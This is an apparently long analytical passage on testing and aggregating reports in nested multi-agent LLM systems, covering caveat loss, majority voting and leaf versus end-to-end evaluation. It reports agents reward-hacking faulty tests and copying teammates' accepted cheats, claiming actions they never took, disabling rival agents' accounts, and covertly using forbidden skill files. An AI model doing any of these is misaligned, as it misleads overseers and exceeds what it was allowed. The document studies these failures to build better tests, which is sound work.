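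The claim that splitting up work can never raise the yield also depends on C, because it requires retention to follow the power law down to the smallest batches. If agents kept practically everything in a batch of ten and lost items only from larger ones, two tiers of ten would deliver nearly all 100 findings, while a single agent would lose many of them. He allows for this possibility but sees no sign of it in the traces, where the agent kept only 57% of items that had no competition. However, useless search results lower that figure. The traces also don't fit a single power law very well. When a batch arrives, the agent mentions about a third of it, whether it holds five results or forty, and most of the loss from crowding builds up later. So it is still unclear whether splitting up work can raise the yield for reports that a parent has commissioned.

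An experiment with actual parent and child agents suggests a smaller loss. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models questions with several parts, such as the publication years of five books. Either a single agent searched for everything, or an orchestrator with no search tool had to delegate the parts to child agents and saw only their final answers. On facts newer than the models' training data, the single agent got 75% right and the orchestrator 66%. The system with the extra tier therefore kept 88% of the single agent's score, compared with the 54% predicted from He's constants. On older facts, both scored 77%.

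Results vary widely around the averages. GPT-5, for example, fell from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth figures. The test is also relatively easy for the orchestrator, because the question lists every item the answer must contain. If a year is missing, the orchestrator can see the gap and send an agent to fill it. An open-ended task has no such list, so a parent agent may not notice that anything is missing.

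The traces in this experiment show some of the ways an answer can be lost between two agents. One child agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated readers. It didn't report the problem, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Another child agent correctly answered that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator discarded the answer because it recalled the year as 2022. When Stojanovska and colleagues instructed the child agents to report failed retrievals, accuracy improved only a little.

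Some children send nothing. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied a system that diagnoses computer faults and leaves it to each worker to hand over its findings. Of 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, and the next stage could not tell this from a search that had found nothing. About half the workers had stopped because they reached their step limit. If the brief required every child to state whether it finished, the next stage could at least tell those two cases apart.

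Evidence can also be lost before it reaches the lowest-level agents. In a separate evaluation of the same system, the program around the agent truncated a third of all tool results before the model read them. It always cut from the end, so one type of record reached the model in 99.3% of the affected calls and another in only 4.7%. Improving how a parent agent combines reports would not recover evidence that its children never saw.

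### The case for adding a tier anyway

He doesn't conclude that people should stop building nested systems. The root's context lasts for the whole task, and an error that enters it stays there. An error in a child's context disappears when the child finishes, unless the child reports it. In a tree with k tiers, the root reads N^(1/k) summaries instead of N findings. If each item it reads is wrong with probability ε, it stays free of errors with probability

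(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

For 100 findings and ε = 2%, this is 13% with one tier, 82% with two and 91% with three. Multiplying these by the yields in the table gives 1.6, 5.2 and 3.1, so two tiers are best. The best number of tiers rises very slowly with the size of the task, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

This formula assumes that a summary of many findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If each child merges ten findings without checking any, errors build up as they did in the supplier calculation, and the root is free of errors 13% of the time, the same as if it had read all 100 findings itself. Some errors disappear because children drop correct and incorrect findings alike. Otherwise, extra layers protect the root only to the extent that the agents in the middle check findings. He also concedes that the formula is too strict in treating one wrong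 fact as a failed task.

Cost is a more practical argument for depth. An agent working alone rereads an ever longer context, so its cost grows faster than the number of findings. By He's estimate, two tiers deliver more findings than one for the same money once a task involves about 400 findings.

### Findings that matter only together

The model treats findings as separate items of equal value. Suppose instead that one supplier in each of the three regions has one late delivery, and that the same shipping company caused all three delays. Each sub-orchestrator leaves out its one late delivery, which is reasonable given the information it has. The root therefore misses the common cause.

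*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) measures this kind of loss in a compatibility task where each agent sees some of the specifications and reports a probability. Two of the models reported exactly the right probabilities, but combining the reports gave the correct answer in only 44 of 60 cases. A model that read the specifications themselves got all 60 right. In a monitoring task where the agents' readings were independent of one another once the machine's condition was known, combining the reports lost nothing. So whether a short report is enough depends on how the agents' pieces of information interact, which the child usually can't tell. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) analyses specialists who write their reports before the coordinator knows what decision it will face. If those reports don't settle the decision, the coordinator has to go back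 to the underlying records.

Summarising a summary loses still more information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of every game fit within that limit, so lack of space cannot explain what the notes left out. In the chain, all six models lost between 19% and 48% of what they gained with the full history.

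Liu then let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier games, instead of only the previous note and one new game, though the next player still received 300 characters. This change recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

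These agents worked one after another on the same problem, so the percentages don't apply to a tree. But the root of the supplier tree is in a similar position to the later players, because the regional reports it reads are summaries of the leaves' summaries. The equivalent remedy would be to let the root open the leaves' reports, though this would fill the context that the extra tier was meant to keep short.

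### Caveats that disappear

A parent can also keep a finding and lose its qualification. Suppose the leaf for B writes that the certificate appears to be valid but that it could not open the issuer's register. If the northern sub-orchestrator shortens this to "certificate valid", it makes a claim that the leaf's report doesn't support, and the root has no reason to ask for more work or to escalate.

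In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether the expressed certainty had changed. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, the certainty of the scientific sentences changed mainly in the first round, but the effect on the radiology sentences grew over later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

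One exception was Llama 3.3, which lowered the certainty of radiology text more often than it raised it. Larger models did somewhat better on some tasks. When rewriting scientific findings as news, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty in 75% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56%. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The instructions mostly made increases and decreases in certainty more equally common, so a sub-orchestrator with such a prompt would still change many caveats. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that 62.5% of summaries of conversations with an unresolved ambiguity presented the matter as settled.

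*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows that losing a caveat can make the next agent more likely to act on a false claim. In one test, agents decided on access requests from a user who was not an administrator. They wrongly granted 81% of the requests when their notes described her as an administrator without qualification, but between zero and 40%, depending on the model, when the notes described her as "probably" an administrator. Adding the label "unverified" to the unqualified statement worked for some models and had no effect on others.

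Two commercial memory products that condense conversations into stored facts produced flat statements of this kind without any attacker. In Kwon's scenarios, Alice had lost her administrator role in a session that was not available to the product. Both products stored the old role as a plain fact, and the agent relying on it wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the agent could also consult a reliable directory, wrong grants fell to zero. The scenarios are few and hand-built, so the rates mean little outside them, but the difference between wording a fact with "is" and with "probably" is too large to ignore. A sub-orchestrator would do better to copy a leaf's hedge word for word than to paraphrase it.

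### When children disagree

A parent can receive a correct finding intact and still choose a wrong one over it. The oracle gap measures this as how often at least one child has the right answer minus how often the system delivers it. The name refers to an imaginary aggregator that always picks the right answer when a child provides it.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of ten copies of a small model. The agents answered a question, revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning, and then voted. The paper measured the gap between how often at least one agent had the right answer and how often the team chose it. Across three models and two sets of questions, this gap ranged from 5.7 to 32.3 percentage points. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the maths problems, but the team chose it for only 20.7%.

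A parent could not close the whole gap. One set was made up of multiple-choice questions with four options, where at least one of ten agents guessing at random would pick the right option 94% of the time. A parent would have no evidence for recognising a lucky guess. Part of the loss happened before the vote. In the worst case, agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning. Teams whose members revised their work alone scored 48.3%. A tree in which siblings don't read one another's reports avoids this problem.

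Majority voting has a sound basis under the right conditions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no rule does better when the agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If their accuracies differ, the best rule gives each agent's vote the weight

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)),

where x is the agent's accuracy and K the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 95% agent should therefore outvote three 70% agents.

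Weights based on accuracy don't solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose three equally accurate leaves check supplier B's certificate. Two open the same outdated page, and the third opens the issuer's register. The vote is two to one for "valid", although both votes for "valid" rest on the same outdated page. Ai and colleagues propose another rule, which uses how often agents' answers match across many questions, and it beat majority voting in their tests. Those frequencies show which agents tend to agree, but not whether two agents opened the same page this time. A parent could see that if the reports named their sources.

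### Reading the evidence instead of counting answers

AgentAuditor, from *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compares agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps, merges the steps that agents have in common, and finds where the agents diverge. At each point of divergence, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. Across four multi-agent frameworks and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting.

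Splitting the cases by whether the majority was right shows a trade-off that the average hides. The figures below are for two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and AMC.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, only a minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, only a minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model that judges the full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
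| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The figures in the voting row follow from the definition of voting. AgentAuditor beats voting on GSM8K if the minority is right in at least one case for every 24 in which the majority is right. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten. The model that judges full answers overturns so many correct majorities on GSM8K that the minority would have to be right more often than the majority for it to match voting. Asking a model to weigh up the answers is therefore not enough by itself to improve on voting. AgentAuditor's advantage also shrinks as the agents improve, to less than one point on GSM8K with the strongest model tested, which has 7 billion parameters.

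On the competition maths problems in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026), at least one agent had the right answer in 83.6% of cases, but voting picked it in 72.2%. The paper's method shows the judging models one line of reasoning per distinct answer, rewritten in a uniform style so that an answer's popularity and polish don't influence them. If the judges disagree, each one decides again with its chosen answer outnumbered. Judges then changed 60% of their wrong choices and 19% of their right ones, so a choice that a judge keeps is more likely to be correct.

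The method recovered 53.6% of the right answers that voting had missed and kept 98.4% of those voting had found. Another method, which has several models verify each answer, recovered 40.0% but kept only 89.1%, for an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than that of plain voting. Recovering minority answers helps little if the parent also overrules too many correct majorities.

Maths suits these methods because each step of the reasoning can be checked in the text. Evidence from tasks with web and file tools is older and weaker. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, had several GPT-4o teams attempt the same task and gave their full logs to a model that chose the final answer. This often beat majority voting, but the model sometimes chose a wrong answer when a team had found the right one. None of these methods helps when every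 child agent makes the same mistake.

They also need the children's reasoning, which most parents never receive. Nesting can hide even the disagreement from the root. If the northern sub-orchestrator settles the two-to-one conflict by vote and reports only "certificate valid", the root has no conflict to audit. The root can still reach the right decision if the regional report adds that one leaf found the certificate expired in the issuer's register.

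## What leaf tests and final-answer tests cannot show

Testing only the leaf agents or only the final answer is easier to set up than scoring every orchestrator. Either can be enough under the right conditions, but nested systems often don't meet them.

### The case for testing only the leaves

A developer who tests only the leaves and concludes that the whole system works is relying on four premises:

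1. The test tasks resemble the briefs that orchestrators write.
2. Combining the reports adds no errors and loses nothing.
3. Leaves fail independently of one another.
4. A leaf behaves the same way in a team as it does alone.

All four can hold when a machine can check the leaves' outputs and a fixed program merges them. Suppose each of the nine supplier leaves receives the same standard instruction and returns only an expiry date, and an ordinary program compares the dates with today's and prints nine rows. The program cannot overlook or reword a row. If each leaf is right 95% of the time, the developer can calculate without running the complete system that all nine rows will be right with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

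Some real work comes close to this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for software vulnerabilities in which separate agents check separate codebases. If one agent misses a bug, the others can still do their jobs. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of front-end and back-end code that meet at an agreed interface.

A leaf test is good at revealing what an agent cannot do. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested coding agents on seven stages of an analysis of fruit fly behaviour. No agent could track the flies' bodies in video, either as a separate task or as part of the full analysis. Passing a single stage predicted much less about how an agent would do in the full analysis.

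### Where the leaf argument breaks

Leaf tests usually give subagents carefully written tasks, so they can miss failures caused by an orchestrator's vague brief. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early version of the company's research product in which the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. All three might have passed a search test with a precise question.

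Even with good instructions, Horstmann and colleagues' agents did worse when they received all seven sets of stage instructions at once and had to complete the whole analysis. Pass rates fell even on stages whose scores did not depend on earlier results. Across six trials, nearly half of the model files submitted for two of the stages broke the format specified in the prompt. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison in isolation but failed it in every end-to-end trial. When the researchers replaced all the earlier outputs with correct ones, Claude Code passed two of three trials. A single agent did all the stages, so some of the difficulty may have come from the long instructions, and delegation can reduce that difficulty. But a developer who multiplied the stage scores together would still have overestimated the end-to-end pass rate.

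In the supplier calculation, the same leaves gave a correct root answer 58% or 95% of the time, depending on the catch rate. Anthropic has since run an experiment that isolates the effect of combining reports. A listener agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The scouts followed scripts, so every listener model had equally good sources, and a test of the scouts would have given the same result for all of them. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

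A group of agents can also choose wrongly when its members together have the facts needed to choose correctly. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. The agents in these groups were peers who discussed the choice and voted, so a parent that collected each agent's facts separately might do better.

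Shared mistakes complicate the calculation further. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, and 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. If the nine supplier leaves always failed together, the table of expiry dates would be completely right 95% of the time instead of 63%. When it was wrong, though, every row would be wrong, leaving the parent no correct row that might reveal the error. The average leaf score is 95% whether the leaves fail together or independently.

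Some failures happen only when many agents act at once. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. A test with one agent would probably have shown only that it was persistent.

### The same agent alone and in a team

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because a model's weights don't change when it joins a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested it with programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

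When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Much of the effect came from the agents' sense that the system allowed cheating. When lone agents' instructions included one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. So an orchestrator could raise the rate of cheating just by describing its acceptance rule in a brief.

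Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 (34%) also cheated. That rate is far below 94% but far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A parent can therefore correctly reject one child's report and still leave an example that other children follow.

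Cheating can spread among the children this way only if they see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Leaves that report only to their parent cannot see one another's work unless they share a codebase. Handing the work to a new agent also seems to help. When the new agent received only the previous agent's notes, it cheated on the next problem in 39% of cases if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

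Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one type of task, and relied mainly on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So how misleading an isolated test is depends on the model.

A team can also become less safe without any bad example to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all on the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

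The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to relax. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Single agents put more weight on catching cases than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's catch rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second job, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's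 score, or even from the same team's behaviour on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none looks after the whole. They used a model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours.

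This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

In some teams, the manager or another agent had to approve each module before the coder could finish. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Eight modules can each deserve approval even if nobody has checked what they do together. The most reliable remedy tried was to write down the safety goals and make a coder responsible for the finished program, with freedom to change any file.

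### The case for testing only the final answer

Srinivasan and colleagues found the gap by scoring the finished program, which is a point in favour of final-answer testing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system instead of its components, because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It adds that this is harder, since the test must include every agent, configured as they will be in use, and run for several rounds so that problems have time to develop.

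The best defence of final-answer testing comes from Anthropic's experience with its research system. Agents that start from the same question can take very different routes to a good answer; one might search three sources and another ten. A grader that requires a certain sequence of steps will mark down good answers reached in ways its designer didn't anticipate. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic therefore advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

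An orchestrator can also have more than one sensible way to handle a doubtful report. If the northern sub-orchestrator doubts the report on supplier B, it could look up the certificate itself, send the leaf back to the register, or escalate to the root. A grader that accepted only one of these would wrongly penalize the other two.

However, the argument is against prescribing steps, and level-by-level evaluation doesn't have to do that. The regional report is also an agent's output, so a grader can check whether an expired certificate was marked valid in it without examining how the sub-orchestrator handled the certificate. Anthropic also wants multi-agent evaluations to judge whether agents reached the right outcome by a reasonable process, and it suggests checkpoints for complex workflows.

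Final-answer graders can be just as rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected problems like this and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

Final-answer testing assumes that someone can check the answer, that errors don't cancel out by luck, that nothing harmful can happen along the way, and that there are enough runs to cover rare paths. These assumptions are reasonable when agents write a small program with thorough tests in a sealed environment, but harder to defend when they recommend a supplier based on live websites.

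### Answers that are hard to check

A research report rarely has one correct version. Anthropic used a model to grade its research system's reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and quality of sources. Human testers noticed, where the automated tests had not, that early agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search results over academic papers and other authoritative sources. An omission can be even harder to notice, such as an expired certificate that the final report never mentions.

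A low score also gives little guidance on what to fix. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a pipeline of eight agents, each working on the previous one's output, and acknowledges that no measure of what the user receives can be traced to a particular agent.

Scores are least informative when every system does very well or very badly. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 sessions with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator, or no leader. In 125 of the sessions, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. The detection rates for the errors were 99.2%, 98.4% and 100%, so the scores did not separate the three structures.

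Fukui did find differences in a separate set of sessions, where the groups discussed an ethical dilemma under pressure. With long ethical instructions, 44% of hidden orchestrators' actions were private monologue, compared with 11% for their workers. He concludes that tests based on output miss distortions in the agents' internal states. The evidence for this is weak, because the two results come from different tasks and the main measures count keywords. The keyword scoring also registered hits in all 60 control sessions, which had no planted errors. The study still illustrates a ceiling effect, where a test is too easy to reveal any difference that may exist.

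Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, so a grader who looked only at the games would have learned little about the teams, which worked very differently. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both groups left most of them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive to assign work to the others made little difference.

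### Right answers reached the wrong way

Two mistakes can produce a correct answer. Suppose the northern sub-orchestrator passes on the false claim that supplier B's certificate is valid, but the root misreads a delivery time and rules out the northern suppliers. The root then recommends a sound southern supplier and passes the final-answer test. If a developer later fixes the delivery-time error, the root may start recommending B, and the fix will look like the cause of the failure.

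*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often runs scored as successful contained a violation. It used τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop mainly by looking at the final state of a database. A model then checked each run for violations such as breaking company policy, inventing data, claiming actions that never happened, or ignoring the customer's wishes. Depending on the agent's model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successful runs had at least one.

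Excluding those runs changed which model looked better. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%. When only clean successes counted, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

Such counts depend on what qualifies as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a related benchmark contained a procedural violation. One common type was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which may be harmless. In contrast, Anthropic gives an example from the same benchmark in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test, but got the customer a better result. Someone has to read the trace to decide whether that was ingenuity or a breach, and the answer depends on what the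 airline wants. These studies tested single agents, so they don't provide a violation rate for trees of agents.

Conflicting instructions can lead agents to do serious harm before a run ends. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in some of these, one agent had first locked the others out and later undone it. A check of the final state could easily miss the lockout.

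These three agents had no common parent. In a nested system, two sub-orchestrators that don't know each other's briefs could put their leaves in the same position. Each leaf would be following its instructions, and the mistake would be in how the work was divided above them.

### Paths that few runs take

Agents vary from run to run, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 completed 79% of its attempts at shop tasks, but it completed only 58% of the tasks on all four attempts, and only 24% on all four without a violation.

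Detecting rare failures requires many more runs. Suppose the root accepts a false certificate in 1% of runs. Twenty runs have an 18% chance of including such a case, and a 95% chance requires about 300. For the thirteen-agent supplier tree, that means 3,900 agent runs. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks makes sense early in development, when changes tend to have large effects, but a test of that size will usually miss a failure this rare.

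Nesting makes failures harder to find by testing the whole tree when they require two faults at once. If a leaf misreads a certificate once in 20 runs and its parent independently skips a check once in 20, both happen once in 400 runs. A developer would need about 1,200 runs of the whole tree for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but only 59 tests of each agent for the same chance of seeing that agent's fault. The parent's tests must give it a wrong report on purpose, as planted-error tests do.

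Testing the middle of the tree requires someone to decide what a good decision would have been. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, labels which tasks call for a child agent and which child would be suitable, so it can score the main agent's choice to delegate separately from the result. Aggregation decisions need similar labels for what a parent should do with a particular set of reports.

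| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf-only | Tasks that a leaf cannot do even with a clear brief | Poor briefs, errors and losses in combining, shared mistakes, and behaviour that changes in a team | Least per run, because one agent runs at a time; the developer needs tasks that resemble real briefs |
| Final-answer | Failures of the whole system that show in a checkable answer, including those that come from interaction | Lucky successes, harm along the way, omissions the grader doesn't know about, rare paths, and the level at fault | Every run uses the whole tree; Anthropic puts multi-agent systems at 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent |
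| Level-by-level | Wrong reports that a parent accepts, correct findings it drops, and the level where this happens | Effects between branches, if the developer tests each orchestrator separately; decisions that the traces don't record | Traces or saved reports from every level, labels for good decisions, and graders that accept several valid choices |

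## Testing an aggregation decision by itself

A developer can test how the northern sub-orchestrator handles a bad report on supplier B without running all thirteen agents. The sub-orchestrator reads three reports and writes one, so the developer can supply the three reports, run only the sub-orchestrator, and compare its report with what it should have written. Software engineers routinely test components this way, with stand-ins for everything a component depends on.

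Researchers have published multi-agent versions of four designs for testing an aggregation decision by itself: replaying frozen reports, planting errors, supplying conflicting reports, and scoring a stage only where the stage before it succeeded. A fifth design, replacing the children with perfect ones, has a published single-agent counterpart. Using the fifth design on an orchestrator, or any of the five on a sub-orchestrator inside a tree, is a direct application of component testing.

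### Freezing the reports

In frozen-report replay, the developer saves the reports that a parent received in earlier runs and gives them to a parent again, word for word. Only the parent runs, so if two versions of it write different regional reports from the same saved reports, the leaves cannot have caused the difference.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare three small models, holding the rest of the team's work fixed and giving each model one role at a time. As the aggregator, which combines several agents' answers to school science questions, the models scored 91.4%, 92.2% and 92.6%. As the reviser, which corrects a draft program, they scored between 79.3% and 92.1%. The aggregator's job was to pick the most frequent answer, so the test mostly measured counting, and the score depended on how often the majority was right.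 The similar aggregator scores are therefore not good evidence that almost any model can combine reports.

The combining step matters much more when it involves judgement. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each question eight times, then compared ways of combining the attempts. With GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, a single attempt was right 27% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 59% of questions. A majority vote scored 33%. A model that read the eight final answers scored 53%, and AggAgent, an agent with tools for searching the eight full traces, scored 56%.

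When the researchers hid the child agents' private reasoning and left only their actions and the results, AggAgent's average score over six benchmarks fell by only 0.03 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. This suggests that a parent benefits mainly from seeing the evidence. The experiment combined repeated attempts at the same question, as if three leaves had all checked supplier B, so its scores don't show how well a parent merges reports on three different suppliers.

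Replay also reduces the cost of testing. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, so testing another parent on the children's saved work costs about an eighteenth as much as starting over.

The developer should run the parent in the program it will use in practice, because a catch rate measures the model and the program together. According to *MASEval* (2026), changing the framework around a model shifts scores about as much as switching to another model of similar capability. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) kept 22 tasks, six models and the judges fixed and replaced only the orchestration program. The new program, their own company's product, cut the average cost per task by 41% and left overall quality about the same. The models that scored highest under the old program gained the most, and declines in particular skills occurred only among the three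 smaller models.

The children wrote the frozen reports in response to the old parent's briefs, so replay can't measure whether a new parent writes better ones. A better parent might have asked for the expiry date and the register entry, and would then never have received a bare "certificate valid". Replay also interferes with one of the eight aggregation decisions, asking for more work. The instructions in *MS-Eval* tell a parent to resume an existing child that already has relevant context, but a frozen report has no child to resume. The developer can prepare answers to likely follow-up requests or start a real child when the parent asks, though using a real child makes the test less repeatable. After a major change to the briefs, the developer needs to collect new reports.

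### Planting a wrong report

Measuring a catch rate requires wrong reports, and waiting for leaves to produce them is slow. If each leaf is wrong 5% of the time, a developer needs about 400 sets of three reports to collect 60 wrong ones. The developer can get them faster by taking 60 correct sets, changing one fact in one report of each, and recording the change. An ordinary program can then often use that record to check whether the error reached the parent's report.

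Each altered set should have an unaltered version for comparison. To show that it noticed the expired date, a parent must accept the original report on supplier B and reject the altered one, since a parent that rejects both may just distrust that report. The planted errors should also resemble errors that children really make. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents' false claims usually overstated success, so a test full of outright inventions could make a parent look better than it is.

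*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 30 runs for each kind. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and always reached the right final answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer 30% of the time. It never recovered when its context contained a false value, when earlier outputs conflicted, or when a step had acted too soon. Retrying did not help in these three cases because the fault was still in the input. When the same calculation was presented as a loan application, recovery from tool failures fell to 70%, and the agent still never recovered from those three faults.

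The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted value early in this chain always makes the final result wrong, so the outcome is partly built into the test. A missed error counts against a parent only if the parent had some way to notice it.

The opposite problem is a test that reveals the answer. Chen and colleagues also tried a policy that repaired corrupted steps. It seemed to work, but further analysis showed that most of the gain came from letting the policy consult a trusted record of the correct values, not from detecting errors. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), an agent that was supposed to work without certain skill files found them on the disk and ran them, though its record showed no skill calls. Similarly, if the parent can open the list of planted errors, the test may measure its use of that list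 instead of its ability to detect errors.

### Supplying reports that conflict

In this design, the developer writes reports that cannot all be true and includes evidence that shows which are. The earlier two-to-one conflict over supplier B would make a good test case if the reports name their sources. The parent should side with the leaf that cites the issuer's register.

The developer should then vary everything that has no bearing on the truth, such as which report comes first, which is better written, and how many leaves are on each side. The developer also needs to split the results by whether the majority was right, as in the comparison of AgentAuditor with voting. Otherwise, the score of a parent that always follows the majority depends only on how many of the developer's cases have a correct majority. Some conflicts should have no answer in the evidence, so that the right decision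 is to ask for more work or escalate.

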